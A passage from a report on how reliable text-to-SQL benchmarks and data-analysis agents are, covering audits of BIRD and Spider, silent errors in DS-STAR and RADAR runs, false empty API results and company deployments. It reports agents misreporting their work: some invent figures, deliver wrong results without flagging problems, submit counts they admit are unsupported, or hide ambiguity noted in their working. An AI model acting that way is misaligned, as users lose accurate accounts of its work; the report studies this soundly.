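Some of the errors in domain knowledge are debatable too. One of BIRD's notes defines a patient's age as the current year minus the year of birth. Jin and colleagues call this wrong because it ignores the birthday, but a system that used the formula was following its instructions, and a hospital might well use the same shortcut. Excluding these cases as well leaves at least 157 BIRD questions, or 32%, in which the query does not fit the question or the data.

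The researchers confirmed a question the review agent had flagged if at least one of the agent's stated reasons was valid. They confirmed 228 of the 274 flagged BIRD questions (83%) and 70 of the 79 from Spider 2.0 (89%). The agent also found 138 of Arcwise's 161 faulty questions. It cost 44 cents per BIRD question and $1.11 per Spider 2.0 question.

The researchers did not fully recheck the questions the agent passed, so its catch rate across all errors is unknown, and the true error rates could be higher than 52.8% and 62.8%. They could also be lower, because the reviewers read the agent's explanation before judging each flagged question and may have been persuaded to count doubtful cases as errors.

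### What happens to scores after correction

To see how much the errors affect scores, Jin and colleagues used their random sample of 100 of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set. They corrected 48 of the 100, changing the gold query in 41 cases and the wording of the question in 19. Then they ran 16 open-source systems on both the original and corrected versions of the sample.

Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower. CHESS, the most accurate system in the comparison of silent failures above, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Contextual-SQL fell from first to seventh, and OpenSearch-SQL from second to eleventh.

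Part of CHESS's gain came from clearer questions. CHESS's answers changed from wrong to right on 26 questions, and for 14 of these the researchers had revised the question or its note as well as the gold query. For the other 12, they had changed only the gold query, and CHESS's original answer already matched the corrected one in 11 cases. So at least 11 of the 38 CHESS queries originally marked wrong were correct. In five of the 12 cases, the annotator had counted repeated rows and CHESS had not.

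The systems' rankings on the original and corrected questions had a rank correlation of only 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With 16 systems, the data are compatible with anything from a slight negative correlation to a fairly strong positive one, so they are weak evidence of how much the corrections changed the rankings. A score on 100 questions also has a margin of error of eight to ten percentage points, so a fall of several places may reflect a small difference in score. CHESS's rise of 19 points is harder to explain by chance.

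Yang and colleagues corrected BIRD's development set and the original Spider's test set, and scores fell. On Spider, DAIL-SQL, which shows the model worked examples from Spider's training data, dropped from 83.7% to 61.8%. On BIRD, a version of CodeS trained on BIRD dropped from 46.3% to 38.1%.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, partly because of a repeated mistake in Spider's gold queries. For example, one question asks for "the name of each aircraft" and how many flights it completed, but the gold query uses an inner join, which leaves out aircraft with no flights instead of listing them with a zero. Over 150 gold queries in Spider's training data follow this pattern, and systems trained on them make the same mistake. Those systems lost credit for it once Yang and colleagues corrected the gold queries. CHESS does not learn from the training examples, but a larger version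 of CodeS, also trained on the benchmark, was one of the four systems that scored lower in the audit by Jin and colleagues. Its score fell from 56% to 52%.

The audits also handled questions differently. Yang and colleagues mostly kept the original wording and changed the gold query, so systems still had to guess what an unclear question meant.

### Why the audits report different error rates

Yang and colleagues found the errors with a tool called SQLDriller. For each question, a model writes ten candidate queries that differ as much as possible. An equivalence checker then builds tiny databases on which the candidates and the gold query give different results. Another model reads the rows and answers the question without writing SQL. If the gold query returns a different answer, the tool flags it and may suggest a candidate as a replacement.

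In two samples of 500 training questions, SQLDriller flagged 81% of the faulty gold queries in Spider and 76% of those in BIRD, with false alarm rates of 11% and 12%. It may do worse on company data. GPT-4's direct answers were right only 42% of the time on tiny tables modelled on a real company's database, compared with 91% for the best models on Spider.

Four senior students then reviewed every question in the two evaluation sets. They found errors in 768 of BIRD's 1,534 questions and 810 of Spider's 2,147. The BIRD rate, 50%, is close to the 52.8% that Jin and colleagues report, but the two figures measure different things. Yang and colleagues found only 33 ambiguous questions in the whole BIRD development set, about 2%, while Jin and colleagues found ambiguity in 16% of their BIRD questions.

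Wretblad, Gordh Riseby and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL*, used a still wider definition that includes spelling mistakes. They reported problems in 52 of 106 questions (49%) about BIRD's bank database, but only 22 of the gold queries (21%) were wrong. In samples of 20 questions from each of four other databases, the share of wrong gold queries ranged from 5% for superheroes to 40% for California schools, so the choice of database can also change an audit's result. When they corrected only the gold queries, GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt did better than the more elaborate DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL using the same model.

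Fully manual reviews have found fewer errors. In *MCI-SQL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) corrected 412 questions, or 27% of BIRD's development set, after one person's annotation, a cross-review and a final inspection. Arcwise's experts found errors in 32% of Mini-Dev. SAR-Agent found 42% more faulty questions in Mini-Dev than Arcwise did, even after the researchers discarded its false alarms.

| Audit | Questions | Share with errors | What counts as an error |
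|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 498, BIRD Mini-Dev | 53% | any of the four patterns, including ambiguity |
| Jin and colleagues | 121, Spider 2.0-Snow | 63% | the same |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,534, BIRD development set | 50% | mostly wrong gold queries |
| Yang and colleagues | 2,147, Spider test set | 38% | the same, including joins that leave out zero counts |
| Wretblad and colleagues | 106, BIRD bank database | 49% | wrong gold queries, ambiguity and spelling |
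| Wang and colleagues | 1,534, BIRD development set | 27% | errors that reviewers found by hand |
| Sabadosh and Kotsovsky | 2,147, Spider test set | 8% | two AI models both call the query incorrect |

Much of the wide gap between the two figures for the Spider test set comes from differences in strictness. Sabadosh and Kotsovsky used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge each gold query. The two models' verdicts differed on another 24% of the test questions, often over whether a small flaw counted. Sabadosh and Kotsovsky also class an inner join that should be a left join as partly correct, while Yang and colleagues class it as wrong.

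Human auditors disagree with each other as well. Sabadosh and Kotsovsky rechecked 16 Spider questions that Liu and colleagues, who made the NL2SQL-BUGs collection, had marked as faulty, and judged three to be correct. They also reviewed 212 queries that both AI models had called incorrect. They agreed that 130 were incorrect, judged 59 partly correct, attributed 16 to ambiguity and considered the other seven false alarms.

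These rates are best treated as estimates made under different rules. Nearly all the evidence is consistent with the gold query being wrong for between a quarter and a half of the questions in the older versions of BIRD's development set.

### Scores and corrected versions in 2026

Google's Gemini-SQL2 scored 80.04% on BIRD in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 72.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9%. Sabadosh and Kotsovsky cite 80.88% for a system based on GPT-4. BIRD has separate rankings, including one for single models that restricts the software around them, so these scores may not be directly comparable.

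BIRD's official ranking uses a hidden test set, which outside auditors cannot check. If 32% of its gold queries were wrong, the lower limit for Mini-Dev, a flawless system would score about 68%, plus any lucky matches. A system could reach 80% only with a lot of luck or by repeating some of the annotators' mistakes. The hidden set may be cleaner. BIRD's paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, reports that data engineers and database students scored 92.96%. They could hardly have matched so many gold results if a third of those results were wrong, unless they followed the same conventions as the annotators.

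BIRD's makers have also corrected the public questions. They updated Mini-Dev in July 2025; Jin and colleagues audited an earlier version. According to the BIRD (2025) dataset card, a team led by five PhD researchers, with help from engineers and master's students, reviewed every question in the full development set. On the corrected set, released in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% and GPT-5.1 scored 64.0%, so correction has not brought ordinary models close to a perfect score.

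Some ambiguity remains, including in the card's own example, a question about how far a school's free-meal rate is from "the county average". The gold query averages the rates of all the schools, giving a small school the same weight as a large one. Dividing all the free meals in the county by total enrolment would be just as reasonable and would usually give a different number. The film-rental question in the study of unstated choices had the same problem.

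Scores on Spider 2.0-Snow have risen much faster. On the leaderboard of XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, a simple agent using OpenAI's o1-preview has a score of 23.58%. By the end of May 2026, the top entry, Native mini, had 90.31%, or 494 of 547 questions. Its 53 failures are fewer than the 58 questions in which Jin and colleagues found errors beyond ambiguity, out of only 121 questions.

Several things could explain this. XLANG Lab updated the gold queries in October 2025, after Jin and colleagues had copied them. A faulty query can also return the right result by luck, and the benchmark accepts more than one result for many questions. But the gold answers have been public since December 2024, so developers can tune a system to match them, including the mistakes. The score shows great progress on the benchmark, but it doesn't mean a system has a 90% chance of answering correctly on a company's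 own data.

Emergence AI, a company that builds AI agents, released a corrected version of the Spider2 benchmark in 2026. The company's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* explains that this version drops 23 questions whose data had changed or whose databases were no longer available. The accompanying notes, *Spider2-E*, add that the scoring program now rejects queries with the answer written into them. Scores on the original and corrected versions are not interchangeable, and neither are scores on the old and new versions of BIRD.

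### Errors that survived expert review

The audits found many errors in these gold queries even though reviewers had already checked them. For BIRD, two annotators worked independently on each question before an expert review. In September 2023, the BIRD team rechecked the whole development set and fixed every error they found, but later audits still found hundreds. The Spider 2.0 team corrected 45% of their examples in a first round of checks and 5% in a second. Jin and colleagues still found errors in most of the queries they could examine, although such a drop in corrections would normally suggest that few errors were left.

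A company's analysts might write more reliable reference queries than benchmark annotators do. Eleven undergraduates wrote most of Spider, and benchmark annotators work on databases they don't use in their jobs. Analysts who know that an event can have several budget rows, for example, are less likely to forget to add them up. But a query that one trained person wrote and another approved is not a safe standard for judging an agent's answer.

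Spending more time on each query may not be the main way to reduce errors. Spider's makers spent over 450 hours reviewing about 10,000 questions, or just under three minutes each. Yang and colleagues had students review the 2,147 test questions for 80 hours, a little over two minutes each, and the students found errors in 38% of them. A stricter view of joins accounts for part of that figure. The students also had help that the first reviewers lacked. SQLDriller had already checked each query on small databases and proposed replacements for many of the suspect ones.

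## Audited runs of multi-step data agents

Most text-to-SQL benchmarks score one query at a time. A data agent usually writes several, saves their results and calculates with what it has saved, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. Suppose someone asks the example company's agent what share of revenue from paying customers comes from the North. The agent first builds a table of those customers' orders, with the unneeded left join to shipments, and names it paying_orders. Then it runs this query:

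```sql
SELECT region, SUM(amount) AS revenue
FROM paying_orders
GROUP BY region;
```

Finally, it divides the North total by the total for both regions. The result is 250 out of 370, or 68%, when the correct share is 150 out of 270, or 56%. Someone who checked only the second query and the division would find nothing wrong, because the repeated order came in with the first step.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. The agents used models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. After a first mistake, they completed the task in only 30.5% of runs and never detected the mistake in 38.5%. In the software and terminal runs, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous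 step was wrong.

Part of that ratio may reflect only the difficulty of the tasks, since a hard task can produce many wrong steps even if none of them causes the next. The type of work also mattered. Agents that fixed software often missed their own mistakes but recovered anyway, which the researchers attribute to rich feedback from the environment. A database gives no such feedback when a query returns a total that is too high.

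### Silent errors in 405 of 580 failed runs

In September 2026, Yan and colleagues audited failures in data analysis. They ran an agent called DS-STAR, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks: KramaBench (104 questions about large, mixed collections of files), DA-Code (500 data-science tasks) and DABStep (450 questions about financial data).

DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of these runs (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking but wrong result and reported no problem. DS-STAR repeatedly verifies its own work, so its own checks had missed these errors.

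The researchers gave each silent error one main category: wrong scope or selection, wrong transformation, wrong calculation, wrong output, or fabricated or unsupported data. Counting trial customers at the example company would be an error of scope or selection, and a join that repeats orders would be a wrong transformation.

In one task, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged the tables without specifying which rows belonged together, so the software paired every row of one with every row of the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five.

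The count of 405 could be too low or too high. It leaves out runs that earned partial credit, some of which also delivered wrong figures. But if these benchmarks contain faulty reference answers, as BIRD and Spider do, some of the 405 results were correct.

### How RADAR checks each step

Yan and colleagues then built RADAR, a system that runs an agent's steps and checks them along the way. The agent has to express each step as one of eight operation types. For example, Scan loads a table, Probe reports the values in a column, Query runs SQL, and Answer submits the result. A Query has to name its input tables and its output.

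After each operation, RADAR stores an execution record of the operation's settings, inputs and output, including the output's columns and number of rows. If a later step uses a table called T3, RADAR can look up what it has recorded about T3 and compare the new step with that record.

RADAR may reject a filter value only if Probe has returned a complete list of the column's values. A list is complete if it has no repeats and its length equals the column's number of distinct non-null values, which must be above zero and within a set limit. If a complete list of countries contains only USA and Canada, RADAR rejects a filter for "United States" and shows the agent the two values. If the agent has seen only a preview of the table, the query runs, because "United States" might appear further down. At the example company, this rule would stop a filter for "Paying" with a capital P.

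When a query combines two tables of several rows each without a condition for pairing the rows, RADAR prompts the agent to add one or confirm that every combination is intended. This rule prevents the 25-row merge. RADAR also rejects column names that none of the inputs contain. When a filtered or joined query returns no rows, RADAR examines the values and join keys and reports what it finds, and the agent decides whether to accept the result.

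The records can help even when no rule applies. When the inner join dropped a year of data, RADAR had kept the output of the agent's own inspection, which showed the year was missing. The agent used that output to repair the join.

On the same 1,054 tasks with the same model, silent errors fell from 405 to 289, and tasks with no delivered answer fell from 84 to 24. The table shows silent errors as a share of the answers each system delivered.

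| Main error | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Wrong transformation | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| The other three categories together | 11.8% | 8.8% |
| All silent errors | 41.8% | 28.1% |

Transformation errors fell from about 120 answers with DS-STAR to 38 with RADAR, which accounts for most of the improvement. Scope and selection errors fell only from about 171 to 161, so their share of silent errors rose from 42% to 56%.

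Part of the gain came from helping the agent find the right material. Before the analysis begins, RADAR searches the files for relevant content and notes how much of each file it has inspected. Removing this stage raised silent errors from 289 to 409, slightly more than DS-STAR made. Removing the checks, feedback and repairs instead raised the count to 377.

The researchers audited their own system, RADAR, and the silent-error counts are from its runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In their KramaBench comparison, which used two other models, RADAR scored 0.738 with GPT-5.6 Luna, while the best competing agent scored 0.610. With GPT-4.1 mini, RADAR scored 0.460 and the best competing agent scored 0.359.

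### Why errors of scope get through

RADAR's rules check for conflicts between an operation and the data, so they can miss errors of scope, which are usually conflicts between the operation and the question. For example, the revenue query without the filter on plan uses columns that exist, has a join condition, and contains no filter value that RADAR could look up. If the agent filtered for 'trial' instead of 'paying', the query would pass because 'trial' would be in the complete list. Yan and colleagues deliberately leave interpreting the question to the model.

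The same reasoning applies to some transformation errors, such as the unneeded join to shipments. That join has a proper condition, and the final table has two rows with or without it, so neither the rule on pairing conditions nor the recorded row count would reveal the repeated order.

Faulty implementation was a bigger problem than scope when Ma and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 104 questions that each require several databases. GPT-5.5 did best, answering 57% correctly. Of the completed but wrong answers, 57% had a sound plan but a faulty implementation, 31% had a wrong plan, and 11% used the wrong data. The benchmark's makers had hidden many values in free text, which makes implementation errors more likely. In one case, an agent's search for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE".

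The categories also differ from RADAR's. Leaving out a condition is a scope error in one scheme and perhaps a wrong plan in the other. GPT-5 assigned the labels, and a human reviewer agreed with it exactly on only 20 of 30 runs. When GPT-5.4 did the labelling, faulty implementations and wrong plans were almost equally common, at 44% and 42%.

### Scope errors in late-2026 models

Better models still make errors of scope. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models available in September 2026 on data from a simulated food delivery company, with 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. Since the researchers control the simulation, they can compute the correct answers from its hidden records instead of relying on an annotator's reading of the data.

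The 210 tasks include dashboards, forecasts and decisions, such as which accounts to ban for fraud. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 34.8% of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 28.6%, GPT-6 Astra solved 27.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 24.8%. The tasks are hard, so these figures don't measure how often agents get everyday business questions wrong.

The dashboard tasks are the closest to the manager's revenue question. Across all models and reasoning settings, the agents published 1,750 tables with the required structure, and 1,171 of them (66.9%) scored zero for their values. The standard is strict, since one wrong cell fails a table, and the total includes weak models.

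One dashboard compared the results of discount offers for members and non-members. The company's database records membership in both contracts and a billing history. When a member's card payment fails, benefits stop after seven days, but the contract stays open for about two more weeks. In 24 of the 47 runs, the agent used the contract dates to determine who was a member.

Twelve of those runs counted 7,664 too many offers as sent to members, less than 1% of the correct 861,125. The error was proportionally much larger in some small groups. It changed the estimated gain from an offer by up to $3,610 per 1,000 messages and reversed the sign of one of 31 comparisons.

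Only Opus 5.5, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol published the right table, each at its highest reasoning setting. All three compared their membership lists with a table of orders that had received a member benefit. At a lower setting, Opus 5.5 checked in one direction and correctly found that 99.9% of the orders with a benefit fell within its membership periods. This check could not reveal customers whom the agent still counted as members after their benefits had stopped.

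GPT-6.1 Sol also checked the other direction, found 1,057 orders from supposed members that had received no benefit, and rebuilt its list. At a lower setting, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 1,363 such orders and traced them to failed payments, but then chose another wrong rule.

In another task, the agents had to count the location reports that a courier app sent. The app reported every half hour while a courier was idle, but the database kept only the hourly reports. Of the 47 runs, 46 got the count wrong, and 29 returned the same wrong figure for January, 13,575,751 instead of 14,541,453. Comparing answers from several agents would have made that figure look more reliable. GPT-6 Astra wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, but submitted it anyway.

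A real company's data could cause more errors of this kind. TextQL, the company behind the benchmark, deliberately left out conflicting figures and old copies of tables. Three consultants who helped design the database called this the biggest difference from their customers' systems.

### Empty results that are not really empty

Some agents also get data from outside services through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, studied what happens when such a service misunderstands a request but reports success. They sent four versions of a request to a commercial service for finding people at companies:

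| Job level | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | not specified | 160,884 |

The service does not recognize "vice_president", so it finds nobody. The size range needs a comma, so the service ignores "51-200" and returns the same number as it would without a size filter. None of the four responses contained an error message.

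The researchers then asked twelve models questions such as how many people work in engineering roles at US companies. The models included DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Large, Grok 4.6, Amazon's Nova Pro, Llama 3.3, and models from Google and Anthropic. The service accepts 18 department names, but "engineering" is not one of them, and its description gives only one example, "executive". Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result.

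| What the agent did after an empty result | Share of 94 runs |
|---|---|
| Tried again before answering | 12% |
| Found the right value by trying again | 0% |
| Told the user that there were no such people | 41% |
| Said so without any caveat | 28% |
| Invented a figure | 12% |

A Google model answered, "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." A Mistral model gave a figure of 5 to 7 million, which did not come from the service. The agents that tried again mostly used synonyms, such as "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec" for information security staff, but the service files these people under "it". One model dropped the department filter and got a count of 42,619,384 people across all departments.

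More than half of the answers included a caveat, and one from an Anthropic model suggested that the department filter might need a different value. Apart from the 12% that tried again, the agents that gave caveats left the problem to a user who could not see the request.

Listing every accepted value in the service's machine-readable description reduced failed requests from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. RADAR's filter rule works on the same principle. An agent can usually list a column's values itself when it queries a company's own database, so this kind of false zero should be easier to avoid there.

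The percentages apply to questions that the researchers designed to trigger the failure. Two other services produced no false empty results, though one caused a subtler error. Its description mentioned only "used or new" cars, so when the researchers asked for certified pre-owned cars, all 23 requests to the service were for used cars and returned a plausible list of the wrong cars. Li and colleagues are affiliated with Monid, the company whose software they used to reach the services.

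*AgentCheck* (2026) reports a similar weakness in five agent configurations tested with deliberately faulty tool responses. Every configuration did worst on faults without an error code, such as outdated or contradictory data. The best configuration overall, which used a DeepSeek model, scored 29 out of 40 on these faults, and one with a Llama model scored 13. On a question about India's current population, three of the five treated a 2011 census figure as current. The other two accounted for the year and gave a later figure.

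### Tasks that leave a choice open

The tests so far usually had one intended answer. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) removed the information an agent would need to identify that answer. Their tasks involve training a statistical model to predict one column of a table.

In one task, the original instruction was to predict "count", the number of bicycle rentals. The researchers renamed that column val_1, added an artificial column called val_2 with the same spread of values, and told the agent to predict "value". They made 51 tasks like this and tested Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5.

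The agents predicted the wrong column in 39 to 63% of runs, depending on the model. Guessing would be wrong about half the time, so these rates mean little on their own. The more important finding is that at most 4% of final answers flagged the ambiguity in a way that would let the user correct the choice, even though some agents had acknowledged it in their working notes. Xu, Lin and Ma found the same lack of disclosure in their study of unstated choices in SQL. Real column names usually give more clues than val_1 and val_2, so agents would probably choose correctly more often on company data.

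In another 61 tasks, the researchers specified what to predict but not how they would score the predictions. Between 16% and 62% of runs failed silently. Some agents optimized for the wrong measure, and others submitted a trivial prediction, such as the same value for every row.

Letting the agents ask one question before they started greatly reduced the share of runs with the wrong column, to between 2 and 24%. Whether the agents recognized when to ask depended on the prompt and the type of ambiguity. With a prompt that discouraged unnecessary questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in 94% of the tasks with two possible columns and in none of the clear versions. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked about a missing scoring measure. A more permissive prompt produced more useful questions but also many needless ones. On clear versions of the column tasks, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions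 were about style.

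## Reports from companies that run data agents

The tests so far used questions that researchers had prepared. Companies that run data agents see the questions employees ask, and a few have published accounts of their systems. Most of these accounts come from people who built the system or who sell a similar one, and many of the reported figures measure usage or speed rather than correctness.

### OpenAI's internal agent

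OpenAI uses a data agent and also sells one. Xu and colleagues at OpenAI described the internal agent in January 2026, when the data platform behind it had more than 3,500 users. By May the platform had about 4,000 users and 90,000 datasets, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026), a newsletter article based on an interview with Emma Tang, who heads the platform team. VentureBeat, which interviewed Tang in March, reported that thousands of employees used the agent itself every day. Tang co-wrote the January post, so all three accounts rely largely on information from her team.

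Tang told VentureBeat that finding the right table is the agent's biggest problem. Some tables include logged-out users and others do not, so a query on the wrong one returns a believable but wrong user count. The model tends to be overconfident about its choice of table and start the analysis too early, so the team prompts it to check more sources first.

The agent also receives descriptions of the tables. Every night, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reads the code that produces the tables and records what each one contains and when to use it instead of a similar one. Table owners add notes, and the agent can save corrections from earlier conversations, either for one user or for everyone. A saved correction can prevent a repeat of an error, but a wrong correction saved for everyone could put the same error into other people's answers.

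To catch declines in quality, the team wrote questions about important metrics and paired each with a gold query. The tests run each query the agent writes, and a grading model compares its SQL and result with the expected ones, allowing for harmless differences such as extra columns. The tests run continuously, but Xu and colleagues give no score. The tests cover only questions the team thought of in advance.

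For other questions, the agent relies on its own checks and on its users to catch errors. The model rates its own work at the end of each task, and Tang said it was "fairly good" at this but gave no figure. ByteByteGo calls the result a "verified answer", but the same model that wrote the query does the verifying. DS-STAR also verified its own work but still delivered 405 wrong results without reporting a problem. OpenAI's employees can flag results that look wrong, and the team investigates them.

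Besides the list of assumptions, the agent's reply includes the SQL, the tables used and a summary of the steps, with links to the query results. While the agent works, it shows which tables it has chosen and why, and a user can interrupt it. But the agent is partly meant for people who don't know the company's tables, and they would struggle to judge a 180-line query. None of the three accounts covers how often people open the SQL or what errors they find when they do.

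### The product OpenAI sells

On September 10, 2026, OpenAI launched a Data agent in ChatGPT Work, its product for workplaces. According to the launch post, *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026), the agent takes metric definitions from semantic layers and other sources that customers already maintain, and users can review the evidence behind each finding. The post reports that nearly all of OpenAI's product team and over two-thirds of its sales and marketing organization use data agents in ChatGPT Work, but it gives no accuracy figure.

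*OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark* (Kerner, 2026) reports an interview with Arpan Shah, a general manager at OpenAI. Shah said the company compares the agent's results with those of its own data tools, but he cited no number. He also said everyone at the company can now get data questions answered without anyone intervening, up from a very small fraction a year earlier.

That is a real gain in convenience, but it is little evidence that the answers are correct. When a question no longer reaches an analyst, the company saves the analyst's time but loses a check, because the analyst might have noticed that the agent used the wrong table.

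### Baidu's fixed compiler

*CoeusBI* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that thousands of people, mostly employees, use at Baidu, the Chinese search company. The team designed it to remove two sources of error: joins and SQL written by a language model.

CoeusBI uses views to do many joins in advance. A view is a stored query that people can treat as a table. At the example company, a view could list every order with its customer's region and plan, so a query for revenue by region would no longer need a join. CoeusBI uses a model to write the views from table descriptions and internal documents. In one of Baidu's business lines, 90.8% of the gold queries contained a join before the views existed, and 25.7% did afterwards. The accuracy of DIN-SQL, one of the systems in the error studies, rose from 6% to 23% on that data.

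CoeusBI's model fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the measure, the grouping, the filters and the period to compare with, instead of writing SQL. An ordinary program, the compiler, turns the form into SQL. The same form always produces the same query, but a form that names the wrong measure still compiles. Experts can also build difficult calculations into the views. For example, a model counting daily active users might fail to count each person only once, so the view contains a ready-made column that always excludes repeats.

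In live use, CoeusBI could express and run 95.3% of queries and sent the rest to experts. This is not an accuracy rate, because all the wrong revenue queries at the example company also ran and would count as successes.

The researchers measured accuracy on 171 standalone questions and 144 questions from conversations, all of which they collected from Baidu's business lines. CoeusBI gave a useful answer to 86.5% of the standalone questions and 83.3% of the conversational ones. The best competing systems reached 59.1% and 56.9%. Three database administrators reviewed each result that differed from the gold result, and it counted as right if at least two of them accepted it. Nobody reviewed the results that matched, so the review could only raise the score. The tests used general models instead of the one Baidu trained for live use, which could be more or less accurate.

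If the 86.5% did hold for live queries, 13.5% would get no useful answer. Subtracting the 4.7% that fail openly leaves 8.8%, or about one query in eleven, that runs and returns something unhelpful or wrong. This is only a rough guess, because the two rates come from different sets of queries.

Lian and colleagues do discuss silent errors. If the system mistakes a new question for a follow-up, it keeps using the previous view. That view may have a column with the right name but a different meaning, in which case the query runs and returns a wrong figure. The system classified about 98% of questions correctly. Because it can still misclassify a question, it displays the chosen measures and groupings so that users can spot a mismatch and try again, but this again depends on users reading them.

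The extended version of *CoeusBI* (2026) describes a three-week trial with 50 business analysts, half of whom were randomly chosen to receive the system. Those analysts completed queries in 55.7% less time on average than the others. The researchers did not compare how many wrong answers the two groups accepted, so the trial cannot show whether the faster group was also less careful.

### A first system below 40%

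*从AI取数到智能分析* ("From AI data retrieval to intelligent analysis", 2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes failure more openly. It reproduces a conference talk by someone whose team built a data agent at an unnamed company. The team began in 2024, encouraged by scores of 85 to 91% on Spider, and built a first version in under a week. That version searched about a million tables for relevant ones and had a model write the SQL in one step.

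On an internal test of about 50 questions, fewer than 40% of the queries returned the right result, and only 50 to 60% had valid syntax. At least one query in ten therefore had valid syntax but still failed. The speaker described SQL that ran but calculated the wrong thing because the model had been given the table descriptions but not the business rules. The test was so small and so unlike real use that even a high score would not have made the team comfortable giving the system to business users.

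Later versions have the user confirm the business area and the tables before writing a query. If several metrics fit the question, the system prompts the user to choose one. It also adapts the query to the user, for example by adding a Singapore filter for an employee who works on that market. The employee probably wants this filter most of the time, but if they ask for a total across all markets and the filter stays in, the answer will be silently wrong. This error is much like the missing filter on plan, except that here the query has a filter it shouldn't have.

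The team eventually decided that a model writing SQL by itself would not become accurate enough, and added a semantic layer.

### How a semantic layer works

At the example company, someone who knows the business could write down the manager's metric once:

```yaml
metrics:
  paying_revenue:
    calculation: SUM(orders.amount)
    filter: customers.plan = 'paying'
groupings:
  region: customers.region
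permitted_joins:
  - orders.customer_id = customers.customer_id
```

For the question about revenue by region from paying customers, the model only has to choose paying_revenue and region. Software then builds the query, including the filter. The only permitted join connects orders to customers, so the model cannot bring in shipments and count order o1 twice. This design makes all three faulty queries for this question impossible.

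Other errors are still possible. If the layer also defines total_revenue, which has no filter on plan, and the model uses that metric, the North total is 230 again. If the finance department decides to subtract refunds and nobody updates the definition, everyone who asks about the South gets 120 instead of 90. Every report would then contain the same wrong figure, so comparing reports would not reveal the error, but correcting the definition once would fix them all.

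The layer may also lack a definition that a question needs. For example, the manager might ask for revenue from customers who have received at least one parcel, but no definition covers parcels. The system can decline to answer, or it can let the model write its own SQL, which brings back the earlier risks. The unnamed company kept both the layer and ordinary text-to-SQL, and uses text-to-SQL for simple, exploratory questions.

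A semantic layer also doesn't control the written reply. In *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026), a research test on Chicago's crime database, only 47% of the answers to single-number questions repeated the number exactly, though some of the changes may have been harmless rounding. In each run, four to six of the 96 questions also produced a wrong result that passed the agent's validation, so the agent didn't retry them.

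### Benchmarks of semantic layers

A much looser kind of semantic layer than the one above is a plain-language document that explains the definitions and goes into the model's prompt. The model can read the rules, but nothing forces it to follow them. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) tested this version. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells semantic-layer software.

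They wrote 100 questions about a 25-table sample database for a fictional retailer and dropped one because its reference query needed too much memory. Three models each answered every question twice, once with only the table structure and once with the table structure and a document of about 9,000 characters. The models had a single attempt and could not look at the data first.

| Model | Structure only | With document | Changed to right | Changed to wrong |
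|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The document helped every model, and by more than the difference between the best and worst models. It prevented some very large errors, such as in a table that recorded each product's stock every day. Models without the document often added up all the days, giving totals about 1,000 times too high. With the document, each model got a few questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it, though this could be chance because there was only one run per question.

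The size of the gain depends on the choice of questions. The benchmark deliberately includes questions that depend on unwritten conventions, such as "sales" meaning online sales. Neither a model nor a person could have known this without the document. The analyst who wrote the document knew the dataset and had not seen the final questions, but a document written before any work on the benchmark might have covered fewer of those questions.

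With the document, the models still failed on almost a third of the questions. Many of these needed calculations that the document did not define, such as percentiles and correlations, and others were ambiguous or needed complicated queries. Rumiantsau and Fokeev did not count the silent failures. They also mention an internal experiment in which an agent that had to look up equivalent knowledge with tools did no better than the models without the document. They give few details, but the result matters because most deployed agents look up knowledge this way.

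The stricter kind of layer, in which software builds the query, scored higher in an April 2026 benchmark by dbt Labs, which sells such a layer. According to Rumiantsau and Fokeev's summary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.0% on a set of insurance questions when it wrote SQL and 98.2% when it used the layer. GPT-5.3-Codex went from 84.1% to 100%. Failures with the layer were usually refusals, whereas failures without it were usually confident wrong numbers. That difference would be more valuable than the higher score if it held in real use. But the test used data that somebody had already modelled, and a company's employees will ask about things that haven't been modelled.

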